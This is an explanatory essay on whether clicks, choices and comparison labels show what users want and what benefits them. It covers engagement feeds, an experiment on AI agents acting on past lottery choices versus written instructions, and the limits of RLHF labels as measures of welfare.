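A third feed showed each person the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that they most wanted to see. It had less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed, and it was less partisan and less hostile. But this was almost entirely because it included fewer tweets from the reader's opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as in the engagement feed. The two feeds also did not differ significantly in how their tweets made people feel about either side.

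Many tweets tied for a place in this feed because participants could answer only "yes", "no" or "indifferent". When the researchers broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets instead of at random, they greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. These feeds were exploratory, and the researchers chose from only twenty tweets, far fewer than a platform could use.

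The answers had no effect on anyone's feed, so the survey was hypothetical in the same way as the votes in which nobody had to pay. A wish to seem reasonable may have led participants to reject angry tweets, but it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. People trying to look fair-minded would probably also have asked for more tweets from their opponents and fewer attacks on them, and the participants did neither.

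The audit compares feeds, not each person's clicks with her answers. Some unwanted tweets may have ranked highly only because Twitter wrongly predicted that the user would engage with them. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users, and one reading of twenty tweets can't show lasting effects. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on users' hostility toward the other party over periods of up to three months.

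### Eating the whole bowl

If the predictions were right, people engage with posts they say they don't want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) offer an explanation using the example of a party guest who eats a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips, or he may wish the host would move the bowl. A well-meaning host who assumes that eating shows what the guest wants, and refills the bowl, could make things worse. The same assumption would probably be safe with salad.

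In their model, a user looks at one item after another. While she is still interested, each item is worth v to her, and after each one there is a probability q that she wants another. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing. But each item has a probability p of tempting her on to the next whether she wants it or not. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality moreishness. Every item also costs her W, the value of doing something else with the time. On average,

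number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to her = (v − W)/(1 − q) − p × W/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first part covers the items she wants and the second covers the extra ones. The formulas apply only if the net value is positive, because she decides deliberately whether to visit and stays away if she expects a net loss.

The table uses invented values, with v at 1.5 and W at 1.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net value |
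|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4/5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds her interest longer | 5/6 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| More moreish | 4/5 | 1/2 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Even more moreish | 4/5 | 2/3 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Too moreish | 4/5 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |

The visits in the second and third rows have the same number of items, but the user benefits twice as much from the visit in the second. A company that sees only visit length can't distinguish the two. If it keeps making the content more moreish, her visits grow from 5 items to 7, and then she suddenly quits because an 8-item visit would leave her worse off than staying away.

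Engagement can mislead even when nobody gives in to temptation. People may watch a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. A chat assistant that took six messages to answer a simple question would have more engagement than one that answered it in one.

The model assumes that a person's real preferences are those of the patient self who wants to leave, not the impulsive self who keeps scrolling. That seems right for someone who regrets most of her evenings online. It is less clear for someone who thinks he ought to be reading a serious book but thoroughly enjoys an hour of football clips, and the model gives no way to tell which of his two selves is right about his welfare.

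### When behavior is good evidence

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that choosing the content that produces the longest visits gives users nearly as much value as possible when no available content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

A fairly small survey could help a company find out whether it can rely on clicks. If the changes that lengthen visits also make people happier with their visits, clicks are probably a reasonable guide. The company could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay. In the fourth row of the table, the user wanted 5 items and saw 7, so the gap between the two would reveal the temptation. But the company shouldn't simply try to close that gap, because people who never visit have no gap.

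Users also do some things more deliberately than others. In the model, impulse can affect how long a user stays on the site but not whether she returns the next day, so a return visit is better evidence than a long session that she values the site. Twitter's users could switch to the chronological feed. If someone tried both feeds and went back to the algorithmic one, that would be good evidence in favor of the algorithm, though many people may never have looked for the setting.

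A click is the closest of these signals to a purchase, because the person gets the post she chose and gives up some of her time for it. Her click may also change what the site shows her next, so it affects her more than a thumbs-up or an Arena vote does. She has little reason to click on something that doesn't interest her, unless she is trying to train the algorithm. But the company controls what she can choose from and how easy it is to stop, and a video that starts automatically can hold her attention before she has chosen anything.

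The Twitter audit provides an outside check on such behavior, but participants judged individual tweets and never used the feed the researchers built from their answers. A stronger test would assign some people to that feed and others to the engagement feed for several months, then let everyone choose which to keep.

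## Lottery choices that instruct an AI agent

Someone who tells an AI agent to book the cheapest flight may get a nonrefundable ticket and a very long layover that she never thought to rule out. She might do better to show the agent which flights she has picked before. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested this idea with lotteries. Participants could win money from the lotteries they chose, so the experiment comes closer to the economist's standard for revealed preference than InstructGPT's labels or PRISM's scores do.

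### Two rounds of choices

Ellis and Huang recruited American adults through Prolific and analyzed answers from 267 of them, after excluding six who wrote useless instructions, such as "select A", and 23 who had pasted text into their instructions.

Each participant first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then spent at least a minute writing instructions for an AI agent, and could look back at their choices while they wrote. Next, they decided whether they would rather have an agent act on their choices or on their instructions. Finally, they chose from 13 new pairs themselves.

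For each participant, the researchers set up two agents with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They gave one, Data-AI, only her first 13 choices and the other, Prompt-AI, only her instructions. Both agents chose from the new pairs, and the researchers counted how often each picked the same lottery as the participant.

Each participant earned $5 plus a bonus. To set the bonus, the researchers randomly picked one of four sets of decisions about the new pairs: her own, Data-AI's, Prompt-AI's, or those of whichever agent she had preferred. They then drew one of the 13 decisions in that set and played out the chosen lottery for real money.

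### What the bonus rewards

Paying people for every choice can give them a reason to misstate what they want. In an example from Ohio State University, someone chooses between an apple and a left shoe, then between a banana and a right shoe. If she gets everything she picks, she should pick both shoes, even if she would rather have an apple than a single shoe. If a coin toss decides which one of her picks she gets, she can't end up with a pair, so she should pick the fruit both times.

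In *Incentives in Experiments*, Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2018) proved that paying for one randomly drawn decision is essentially the only incentive compatible payment rule for experiments with several tasks. They assumed that people never give one set of answers when another would leave them better off under some draws and at least as well off under the rest.

This reasoning applies to the 13 new choices. Each has a 1 in 52 chance of deciding the bonus, and if it does, the participant gets the lottery she picked.

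The first 13 choices work differently because they affect the participant's bonus only through Data-AI. That agent's decisions count with a probability of one in four, or one in two if the participant preferred it. She has a reason to choose honestly if she expects the agent to imitate her. But if she thinks she is too timid, she might pick bolder lotteries than she wants to train a bolder agent. People also changed how they played the ultimatum game when they thought they were training an AI. Prompt-AI's decisions count with the same probabilities, which gives the participant a reason to write useful instructions.

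Even for the new choices, the rule may not reward honesty for everyone. Under expected utility theory, a lottery is worth the average of the values a person puts on its prizes, weighted by their chances. Cox, Sadiraj and Schmidt (2014), in *Paradoxes and mechanisms for choice under risk*, describe someone who departs from this theory by giving the best prizes a little too much weight. She prefers a sure $30 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. But if she faces that choice twice and a coin toss decides which answer counts, she would rather take the $30 once and the gamble once than the $30 both times. On her scale, the $30 is worth 5.48, the gamble 5.36 and the mixture 5.53. Under expected utility theory, the mixture's value would be exactly halfway between the other two, so she would gain nothing by hedging.

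*Incentives in experiments with objective lotteries* (2019), a follow-up by Azrieli and colleagues, points out that the problem arises only if people combine the random draw and the lotteries into a single gamble. Someone who judges each question separately can violate expected utility theory and still answer honestly.

Some people seem to hedge. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) told participants that they would face the same question three times in a row and that only one decision in the whole experiment would count. Even so, 71 percent gave different answers to the same question, and most of them said they did so on purpose. Ellis and Huang did not repeat questions in this way, which probably made hedging less tempting.

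### How well the agents predicted new choices

Data-AI matched more of the participants' new choices than Prompt-AI did, for every type of question.

| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Data-AI | Prompt-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 99% | 95% |
| Test of expected utility theory | 6 | 70% | 66% |
| Hard | 5 | 69% | 66% |
| All | 13 | 74% | 71% |

In easy pairs, one lottery was clearly better or paid much more on average, while hard pairs had no obvious answer. The other six pairs tested for well-known violations of expected utility theory. As an example with invented prizes, suppose someone chooses between a sure $10 and an 80 percent chance of $14, then between a 25 percent chance of $10 and a 20 percent chance of $14. The second pair divides both chances by four, so the theory implies that she should choose the same prize both times. But people often take the sure $10 and then the 20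 percent chance of $14. The economist Maurice Allais drew attention to violations like this in 1953.

The overall gap of three points is about one extra correct prediction in 30. The gap looks larger when compared with an agent that knew nothing about the participant, which matched 65 percent of choices. Past choices added 9 points to that baseline, and instructions added 6.

No agent could have reached 100 percent, because people don't always make the same choice when asked again. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, found that people who saw the same pair of gambles again made the same choice 80.7 percent of the time. Someone who picks her favorite of each pair 89 percent of the time would repeat her choice about 80 percent of the time, and an agent that knew all her favorites would still be wrong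 about 11 percent of her choices. The gambles were different from Ellis and Huang's, so this is only a rough guide to how well an agent could do.

Data-AI needed only two past choices to do as well as Prompt-AI, if those choices came from the hard pairs or the tests of expected utility theory. With two choices from easy pairs, it matched only 68 percent, presumably because nearly everyone answers those pairs the same way.

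The language model also did no better than a standard economic model. Ellis and Huang fitted a model of risk aversion to each participant's first 13 choices, using the logit formula to allow for errors. This model matched 75 percent of new choices, which is statistically indistinguishable from Data-AI's 74 percent.

### Instructions written by an AI

Prompt-AI might have done worse because words convey attitudes to risk poorly, or because the participants wrote poor instructions. To find out which, Ellis and Huang gave Claude each participant's first 13 choices and asked it to write instructions on the participant's behalf. Agents given only these instructions matched 73 percent of the participants' new choices, significantly more than Prompt-AI and about as many as Data-AI. Words can therefore convey nearly all the useful information in the choices.

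Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, while the participants' averaged 239. Claude used the words "expected" and "value" seven times as often as participants did, and participants used "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude did.

A second test, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, counts against the explanation that Claude is simply good at writing for itself. GPT's match rate was 71 percent with instructions it wrote itself, no better than with the participants' instructions, and 74 percent with Claude's.

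Ellis and Huang conclude that people struggle to put their preferences into words. Participants whose instructions were more like Claude's tended to have a smaller gap between their two agents, but this similarity explained only about 1 percent of the variation in the gap.

Some participants may also have decided that longer instructions weren't worth the effort. Raising the match rate from 71 to 73 percent would change which lottery determined the bonus only about once in 200 times, or once in 100 for someone who preferred Prompt-AI. The experiment doesn't distinguish people who couldn't describe their preferences from people who could have done so with more time and a stronger incentive.

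### Which agent suited whom

Data-AI did better for 46 percent of participants and Prompt-AI for 28 percent, and the two tied for the rest. The advantage of using past choices was largest among participants who often violated expected utility theory. Participants could make up to four violations in the first round, and three quarters made at least one. The two agents did about equally well for those who made none. Each violation was associated with a drop of 4.1 points in Prompt-AI's match rate and 2.6 points in Data-AI's.

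Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are easier to act on than to describe. These participants may also choose more randomly. Someone who flipped a coin for every answer would show about two violations on average, and Agranov and Ortoleva found that people who change their answers are more likely to violate the theory. Randomness would explain why both agents did worse for these participants, but not why Prompt-AI's results fell further.

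Leaving out ties, 56 percent of participants had preferred the agent that turned out to be more accurate for them, which is not significantly better than guessing. Most participants preferred the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the mistakes came from wrong expectations. On average, those who preferred Prompt-AI expected it to be more accurate for them, but Data-AI was. Those who preferred Data-AI were right on average but greatly overestimated how much more accurate it would be.

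The 56 percent figure is weaker evidence of poor judgment than it seems, because the experiment provided little information about which agent was better for any one person. The two agents disagreed on only a quarter of the new pairs, or about three per participant. Data-AI led by three points overall, so it must have been right in about 57 percent of those disagreements. If that rate were the same for every participant, and each had three disagreements, Data-AI would win for only about 60 percent of them, and Prompt-AI would win for the other 40 percent by luck. The actual split, without ties, was 62 to 38. Much of the apparent difference between people could therefore be chance, and even someone who knew which agent was better for her in the long run would often have been counted as wrong.

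People who give an agent both kinds of information can't count on it to favor the more accurate kind. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time and GPT 49 percent. Ellis and Huang link this gap to differences in how Anthropic and OpenAI train their models but did not test that explanation.

### Instructions to bargaining agents

Ellis and Huang's participants may have written poor instructions because they weren't sure what they wanted. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra removed this possibility by giving everyone the same goal. Participants wrote instructions for agents that would bargain over a used Toyota. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could pay a dealer $22,000, so a deal left $4,000 to divide. Participants earned larger bonuses when their agents won more of this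 money. Participants saw examples of good and bad instructions and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked.

The results varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves, and they depended systematically on who had written the instructions. Different tastes can't explain this, since everyone wanted the same thing. Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goal "machine fluency". But the task also required a bargaining strategy, and someone who had no idea what to offer first would write poor instructions however well she expressed herself.

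How much instructions matter seems to depend on the task. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given their agents. After adjusting for asking prices, the effect on sale prices was not statistically significant.

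Anthropic also secretly gave some employees agents that ran on a weaker model. These agents got worse prices, but the employees rated the deals just as fair. Of 28 people who had the stronger model in one run of the market and the weaker one in another, 17 preferred the stronger model's results and 11 preferred the weaker model's.

### What the match rate leaves out

Ellis and Huang count an agent as successful when it picks what the participant later picks for herself. If she misreads a question and takes the worse lottery, an agent that picks the better one for her loses a point. If she picks the sure $10 and then the 20 percent chance of $14, an agent has to copy both choices to get full marks. Anyone who thinks people should follow expected utility theory would say that at least one of those choices was a mistake. Others would say that certainty is worth something in itself, and the match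 rate can't show who is right.

The design also favored past choices over instructions. Most of the new easy and hard pairs were slightly altered versions of earlier ones, and two had the same lotteries with prizes ten times as large. Data-AI could therefore do well by staying close to the earlier choices. Instructions might have an advantage when the new decision is unlike any earlier one, as when a traveler who has never booked a long flight writes "no overnight layovers."

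Small money lotteries are also unusually simple. Each has a few prizes with known chances, and only the participant wins or loses. Choosing a flight involves price, comfort, timing and perhaps a family's plans. Instructions for choosing a flight would be harder to write, but it would also take more than two past choices to show what the traveler cares about.

### What an ordinary label lacks

A participant who chose a lottery from a new pair might be paid based on that lottery. Her first 13 choices could also affect her bonus, because Data-AI learned only from her and acted only for her. A labeler usually has neither stake, because she doesn't receive the output she picks and her label is one of many.

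The lottery experiment also had a better outside check. Ellis and Huang compared the agents' decisions with new choices that participants made for themselves, with money at stake. A developer who tests a reward model on more labels from the same workers learns only whether the model can predict their labels.

Finally, participants knew exactly what they were choosing between, because the screen showed every prize and the chance of winning it. A labeler comparing two answers about a drug dose may not know which is correct, and nobody tells her later whether the patient recovered.

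## What a comparison label can show about welfare

Suppose a man with a sore knee asks a model whether he can keep running. Answer A tells him to rest for a month and see a physiotherapist. Answer B suggests some exercises and tells him to carry on. A labeler picks A. A developer who wants to conclude that answers like A make people's lives go better has to make four inferences:

1. The labeler thought A was the better answer.
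2. The runner would prefer A too.
3. Getting the answer he prefers would be good for him.
4. A single score can combine the effects on him with the effects on everyone else.

Small doubts about each step add up. If each of the first three inferences held for 80 percent of labels, independently of the others, all three would hold for only about half.

### From the pick to the labeler's judgment

A labeler may pick A out of haste, to please the client, or without a real opinion. Even a careful and honest labeler may be judging something other than the two outputs.

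*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a quick road along a cliff or a slower road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. But a labeler who expects the trained car to be clumsy has reason to pick the inland road, because a clumsy car could drive off the cliff.

To test whether people think this way, the researchers showed some participants a video of a car driving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos of legal driving, in which one drive was faster and the other more cautious. People who had seen the crash leaned more toward caution than people who had seen the good driving, but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that saw neither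 video. The analysis covered only 138 of the 259 participants, and only the answers they were extremely confident about, so ordinary labelers might react more or less strongly.

A label can reflect a labeler's forecast about the model as well as her opinion of its outputs. For example, a labeler comparing text answers might pick a vague one over a precise one that happens to be right, because she thinks the model often invents facts and wants to discourage guessing.

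Developers can soundly infer a labeler's judgment from their pick if the labeler reads both answers, has an opinion, knows which question they are answering and gains nothing by misreporting. Developers can test some of these conditions by repeating comparisons and asking labelers to explain a sample of their picks.

### From the labeler's judgment to the user's preference

OpenAI asked its labelers to work out from the prompt alone what a customer wanted. Some of the best evidence on how well people make such guesses comes from medicine. When a patient is too ill to decide, doctors often turn to a relative or friend, called a surrogate, who is supposed to make the choice the patient would have made.

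To find out how well surrogates do this, researchers describe an imaginary illness to a patient who can still decide. They might ask whether she would want doctors to restart her heart if she were in a coma after a stroke. They separately ask her surrogate to predict her answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) reviewed 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

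*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, gives a similar median of 71 percent. It includes one study from 1994 in which earlier discussion was associated with better predictions. According to *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, the only apparent effect of these discussions is that surrogates are less likely to say they don't know.

A follow-up paper, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007), compared surrogates with a rule that ignored who the patient was. The rule, based on surveys of what most Americans want, predicts that people want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5 percent of the time and surrogates 78.4 percent. These scenarios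 were probably easier than average, since surrogates did better on them than in the full review.

A surrogate can also have high accuracy while knowing little about a particular patient. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, surrogates correctly predicted whether a patient would choose a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment for 96 percent of 200 patients. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so predicting "yes" every time would have been right for 97.5 percent. Surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused it.

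These figures don't apply directly to labelers. Most prompts are not about life and death, and one answer is often plainly better. But a labeler usually knows far less about the user than a wife knows about her husband. If close relatives do no better than a rule about what most people want, labelers probably don't either. Their labels could still be a good guide to what a typical user wants, even if they are wrong for most users who want something unusual.

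Surrogates' own views seem to be part of the problem. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* reports that surrogates believed they should respect their partner's wishes but could not fully set aside their own. Other surrogates may not be trying to predict wishes at all. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 percent of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. Similarly, a labeler who has to pick the more helpful answer might pick the one that recommends rest because she thinks rest would be good for the runner, even though she suspects he would rather hear that he can run. Her label would then be a guess about his welfare and would give no evidence of his preference.

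Such guesses may depend heavily on the ideals of the person guessing. For *What Motivates Paternalism?* (2021), Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels had 303 people in Cologne decide which payments another participant could choose from. One menu offered €15 in six months, €2 today plus €9 in six months, or €4 today plus €2 in six months. The deciders could remove options, or leave them in and advise against them. Their decisions did not affect their own pay. Of the deciders, 31 percent removed the option with €4 today, while 5 percent removed the €15 option. When people restricted a menu, they said 65 percent of the time that the restriction left the other person better off.

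People who were more patient with their own money imposed more patience on others. They also wrongly expected other people's choices to resemble their own. However, Ambuehl and colleagues found that people were stricter when they knew the other person regretted being impatient than when they knew the person was happy about it.

Labelers can, in effect, remove people's options indirectly, because a model trained on their labels may rarely produce the kind of answer they rejected. A labeler who would rest her own knee might assume that the runner would too, or that he should.

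A labeler's choice is good evidence of a user's preference if she is trying to predict it and knows enough about him, or if nearly everyone wants the same thing. A developer could check by letting users choose between the same answers and comparing their choices with the labels. It would need to look separately at users who disagree with the majority, because labels could match most users' choices and still miss theirs, just as the surrogates failed to identify patients who would refuse the drug.

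### From the user's preference to the user's welfare

People sometimes prefer things that won't make their own lives go better. The economist Amartya Sen's *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) makes this point against revealed preference theory, using the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by being selfish, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither is selfish than if both are. As an invented example, suppose two neighbors share a well during a drought, and each saves water out of a sense of duty. An economist who saw only their choices would conclude that each prefers saving water to watering her lawn. But each would be better off watering her lawn, whatever the other did.

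Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, made the argument more general. Peter and Schmid (2005) explain in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* that it depends on separating self-interest from sympathy and commitment. You act from sympathy if you help a stranger because his pain upsets you, so that helping him makes you feel better too. You act from commitment if you help because you think it is right, although you expect to be worse off. Someone who has made a serious mistake at work might prefer an answer that helps her confess over one that helps her hide it, and might lose her job after confessing. Her preference could be sincere and well informed without being evidence that the answer was good for her.

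Checking choices for consistency won't reveal which motive produced them. A guest who wants an apple but thinks it rude to take the last one will take an apple when there are two in the bowl and nothing when there is only one. Her choices are consistent, but she seems to change her mind about apples if we don't know her reason. Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms, which a comparison label doesn't record.

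The philosopher Daniel Hausman (not Jerry Hausman, who attacked contingent valuation) and Michael McPherson accept that satisfying a preference is not the same as being better off. But they argue that people's preferences are good evidence of their welfare when they are looking after their own interests, know the relevant facts and are competent to judge what will benefit them.

A regular customer buying her usual coffee probably meets these conditions. People who ask a model for advice often don't, because they are asking about something they don't know. The runner can tell which answer is friendlier, but he probably can't tell which is right about his knee, since he needed to ask. His preference is better evidence when he asks for a dinner recipe or a birthday message.

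Sarch (2015) objects that Hausman and McPherson still have to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence of welfare, or at least the best available. To show this for preferences between AI answers, a developer would need some other sign of how users' lives went, such as whether the runners' knees healed. Healed knees are only part of a good life, but if runners who got the answers they preferred had more injuries, the developer would know to give those preferences less weight.

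Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to keep welfare economics based on choice without assuming that people choose consistently. In a 2009 paper, they proposed looking at a person's choices under many conditions, such as different orders of presentation. One option counts as better for her than another only if she never chooses the other when both are available. If the runner picks A whichever answer comes first, and whether he reads them before or after a run, then A is better for him by this test. If he picks A at home but B when his friends are waiting in the park, the test doesn't rank the two. The analyst may also discard choices that rest on a clear misunderstanding, such as misreading "month" as "week".

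With this approach, nobody has to decide which of the runner's moods represents his true self, but it gives less guidance the more his choices vary. It also needs far more evidence than a typical set of labels contains, since a pair of outputs may get only one label, from someone who isn't choosing for herself.

Deciding which choices to discard is also hard. Economists often treat impatience as a mistake when the temptation of immediate money leads people to abandon their own plans. The researchers removed that temptation by delaying all the payments by a week, but the people in Cologne were at least as strict about which options they removed. If they had been worried about the temptation, they should have removed fewer. Ambuehl and colleagues conclude that they disapproved of impatience in general. A labeler who thinks she is correcting a user's mistake might likewise just disapprove of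 his tastes.

In "The Case for Mindless Economics" (2008), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue that economists use preferences to explain and predict choices, and that a theory can do this well whether or not people choose what makes them happy. On their account, when economists say that a policy improves someone's welfare, they mean that she would choose it, not that it would make her happier.

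This definition would support modest claims about RLHF. A reward model that accurately predicts labelers' picks succeeds at its task even if the picked answers benefit nobody. But preference would then imply welfare only by definition, so a company could not tell customers that its model improves their lives in the ordinary sense. Even this definition concerns what a person would choose for herself, which a paid labeler's pick doesn't show.

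### Standards for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers should stop treating preferences as the target. People's preferences change as they learn and as they adapt to what is available, even in oppressive or addictive surroundings. A model that serves someone for years therefore has no fixed set of preferences to satisfy, and it may change that person's preferences as it tries to satisfy them.

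They propose training a model to meet standards that suit its role. They suggest that a good assistant helps a person understand a hard choice but leaves the decision to him, respects the values behind his request, and may refuse to help him hurt others. It also doesn't assume it knows exactly what he wants. By this standard, the best answer for the runner might be to explain the risks of both options and ask him how much his next race matters.

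A labeler who applies such a standard only has to judge whether the answer meets it, which is close to what OpenAI's labelers were already doing. She doesn't have to guess what the user prefers or what would improve his life. But whoever writes the standard still has to show that assistants that meet it do people good.

Defenders of preferences can reply that the problem is uninformed preferences. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues that satisfying informed preferences constitutes welfare and is not merely evidence of it. On such a theory, rest is better for the runner if he would choose it once he understood the damage to his knee, whatever he says now. A labeler trained as a physiotherapist might then know more about his informed preference than he does.

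They could add that role-based standards ultimately depend on preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the standards, and people presumably negotiate for what they want.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept informed preferences as a partial solution, but point out that some changes in preference have nothing to do with information. Suppose someone talks to an AI companion every evening for a year and gradually loses interest in her friends. She may be equally well informed before and after, so it is unclear which preferences the companion should serve. This difficulty seems serious for a model that people use every day, but smaller when someone asks a single question about a knee.

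A developer could justify inferring users' welfare from their preferences by showing that the users meet Hausman's conditions for the kind of question being asked. It could instead adopt the informed-preference theory and find out what users would want if they knew more. A quick choice between two answers doesn't provide enough evidence for either approach.

### From many users' welfare to a single score

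Even if every label showed which answer would make a particular user's life go better, a reward model's scores would not measure welfare. Suppose three users ask for a diet plan. Answer A is strict and B is gentle. A works slightly better for two users but triggers an eating disorder in the third.

| User | Change in welfare from A instead of B | Label |
|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | A |
| Second | +1 | A |
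| Third | −10 | B |
| All three | −8 | 2 to 1 for A |

A gets two thirds of the labels, so the Bradley-Terry formula puts its score ln 2, or about 0.69, above B's. If the penalty for drifting from the original model has a strength of 0.1, ideal training would multiply the odds of producing A rather than B by 1,024. Yet total welfare is 8 units higher with B, and the labels would be the same even if the third user lost 1,000 units.

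If people's picks are noisy, the labels can contain some information about the size of gains and losses. Suppose each user follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with her own gain or loss in place of the gap between scores. The first two users then pick A only 73 percent of the time, because they have little at stake, and the third almost never does. Over many labels, A wins 49 percent of the time, so B scores slightly higher. If all three users become more careful, the effect in the formula is the same as doubling every gain and loss. The first two then pick A 88 percent of the time, and A wins with 59 percent. In this case, more careful labeling makes the score a worse guide to total welfare.

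Noise also determines the scale of the scores. Researchers, including Dandekar and colleagues, often account for noise by multiplying the values of the outputs in the formula by a factor, α, which is larger when picks are less noisy. They can infer only the product of α and the difference in value between the two outputs from the picks. If 75 percent of picks favor A, the product is 1.10, which could equally mean a difference of 1 with an α of 1.10 or a difference of 10 with an α of 0.11. Labelers may find it easy to choose between two jokes and hard to choose between two drug doses. The reward model would then score the jokes further apart than the doses, although the choice of dose matters much more.

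The scores have no natural zero either, so a developer could add a different constant for every prompt without changing any prediction. Rawat uses an example about keeping or replacing an engine to show what can go wrong. He starts with known rewards, works out how an ideally trained model would choose, and then calculates rewards from those choices, using the formula behind a training method that uses no separate reward model.

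| Mileage | Decision | True reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Low | Replace | −0.50 | −1.26 |
| High | Keep | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| High | Replace | −0.50 | −0.40 |

The recovered rewards give the correct gap between keeping and replacing an engine, 1.5 at low mileage and 0.7 at high mileage. But they make keeping a high-mileage engine look slightly better than keeping a low-mileage one, when it is much worse. Anyone who used reward scores to compare how much two users gained from answers to different prompts could make the same mistake.

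The ranking can even depend on which other outputs the developer includes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result that training on pooled labels is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. Suppose the developer adds two more diet plans, C and D. The first two users rank the plans A, B, C, D, and the third ranks them B, C, D, A. If all three users compare every pair, A wins six comparisons and B wins seven, so B now scores higher, even though no user has changed her preference between A and B.

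Total welfare is only one possible standard. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding up people's utilities. He assumed that every individual obeys expected utility theory, that society's choices do too, and that society prefers one option to another whenever everyone does. From these assumptions he proved that society must maximize a weighted sum of individual utilities. Neither the theorem nor comparison labels determine the weights.

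Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights by imagining someone who has an equal chance of being any of the people affected. With the diet plans, that person would expect to lose about 2.7 units from A, so she would choose B. But many people violate expected utility theory, and most of Ellis and Huang's participants did so at least once. The theorem therefore describes an ideal more than it describes actual users.

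A developer could also give priority to whoever would be worst off. If all three users start from the same level of welfare, that rule favors B even when the third user loses only 1.5 from A, although A would then have the higher total. Rawat mentions MaxMin-RLHF, a version of RLHF that uses an egalitarian rule of this kind. Ordinary RLHF also combines people's labels according to some rule, but developers may not realize they have chosen one.

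Some of the people a model affects may not have provided any labels. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers might measure the users' immediate enjoyment, but it leaves out the writers of those stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto. They also suggest giving more weight to the people most at risk when judging harm, because most labelers may not notice some forms of discrimination.

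Giving each user a different answer would avoid some of these conflicts. The first two users could get the strict plan and the third the gentle one. But the model would have to know who is at risk, and PRISM's short conversations revealed little about what made individuals different.

For a single score to represent total welfare, the developer would have to count everyone an answer affects, measure their gains and losses in a common unit, use the same zero for every prompt and justify the weight it gives each person. It could start by asking users how much better one answer is, perhaps in hours of their time. If the first two users each said the strict plan was worth an extra hour, and the third said she would give up ten hours to avoid it, the total would favor the gentle plan. But an hour may be worth far more to a nurse with two jobs than to someone who has retired, so the developer would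 still need a reason to count their hours equally.
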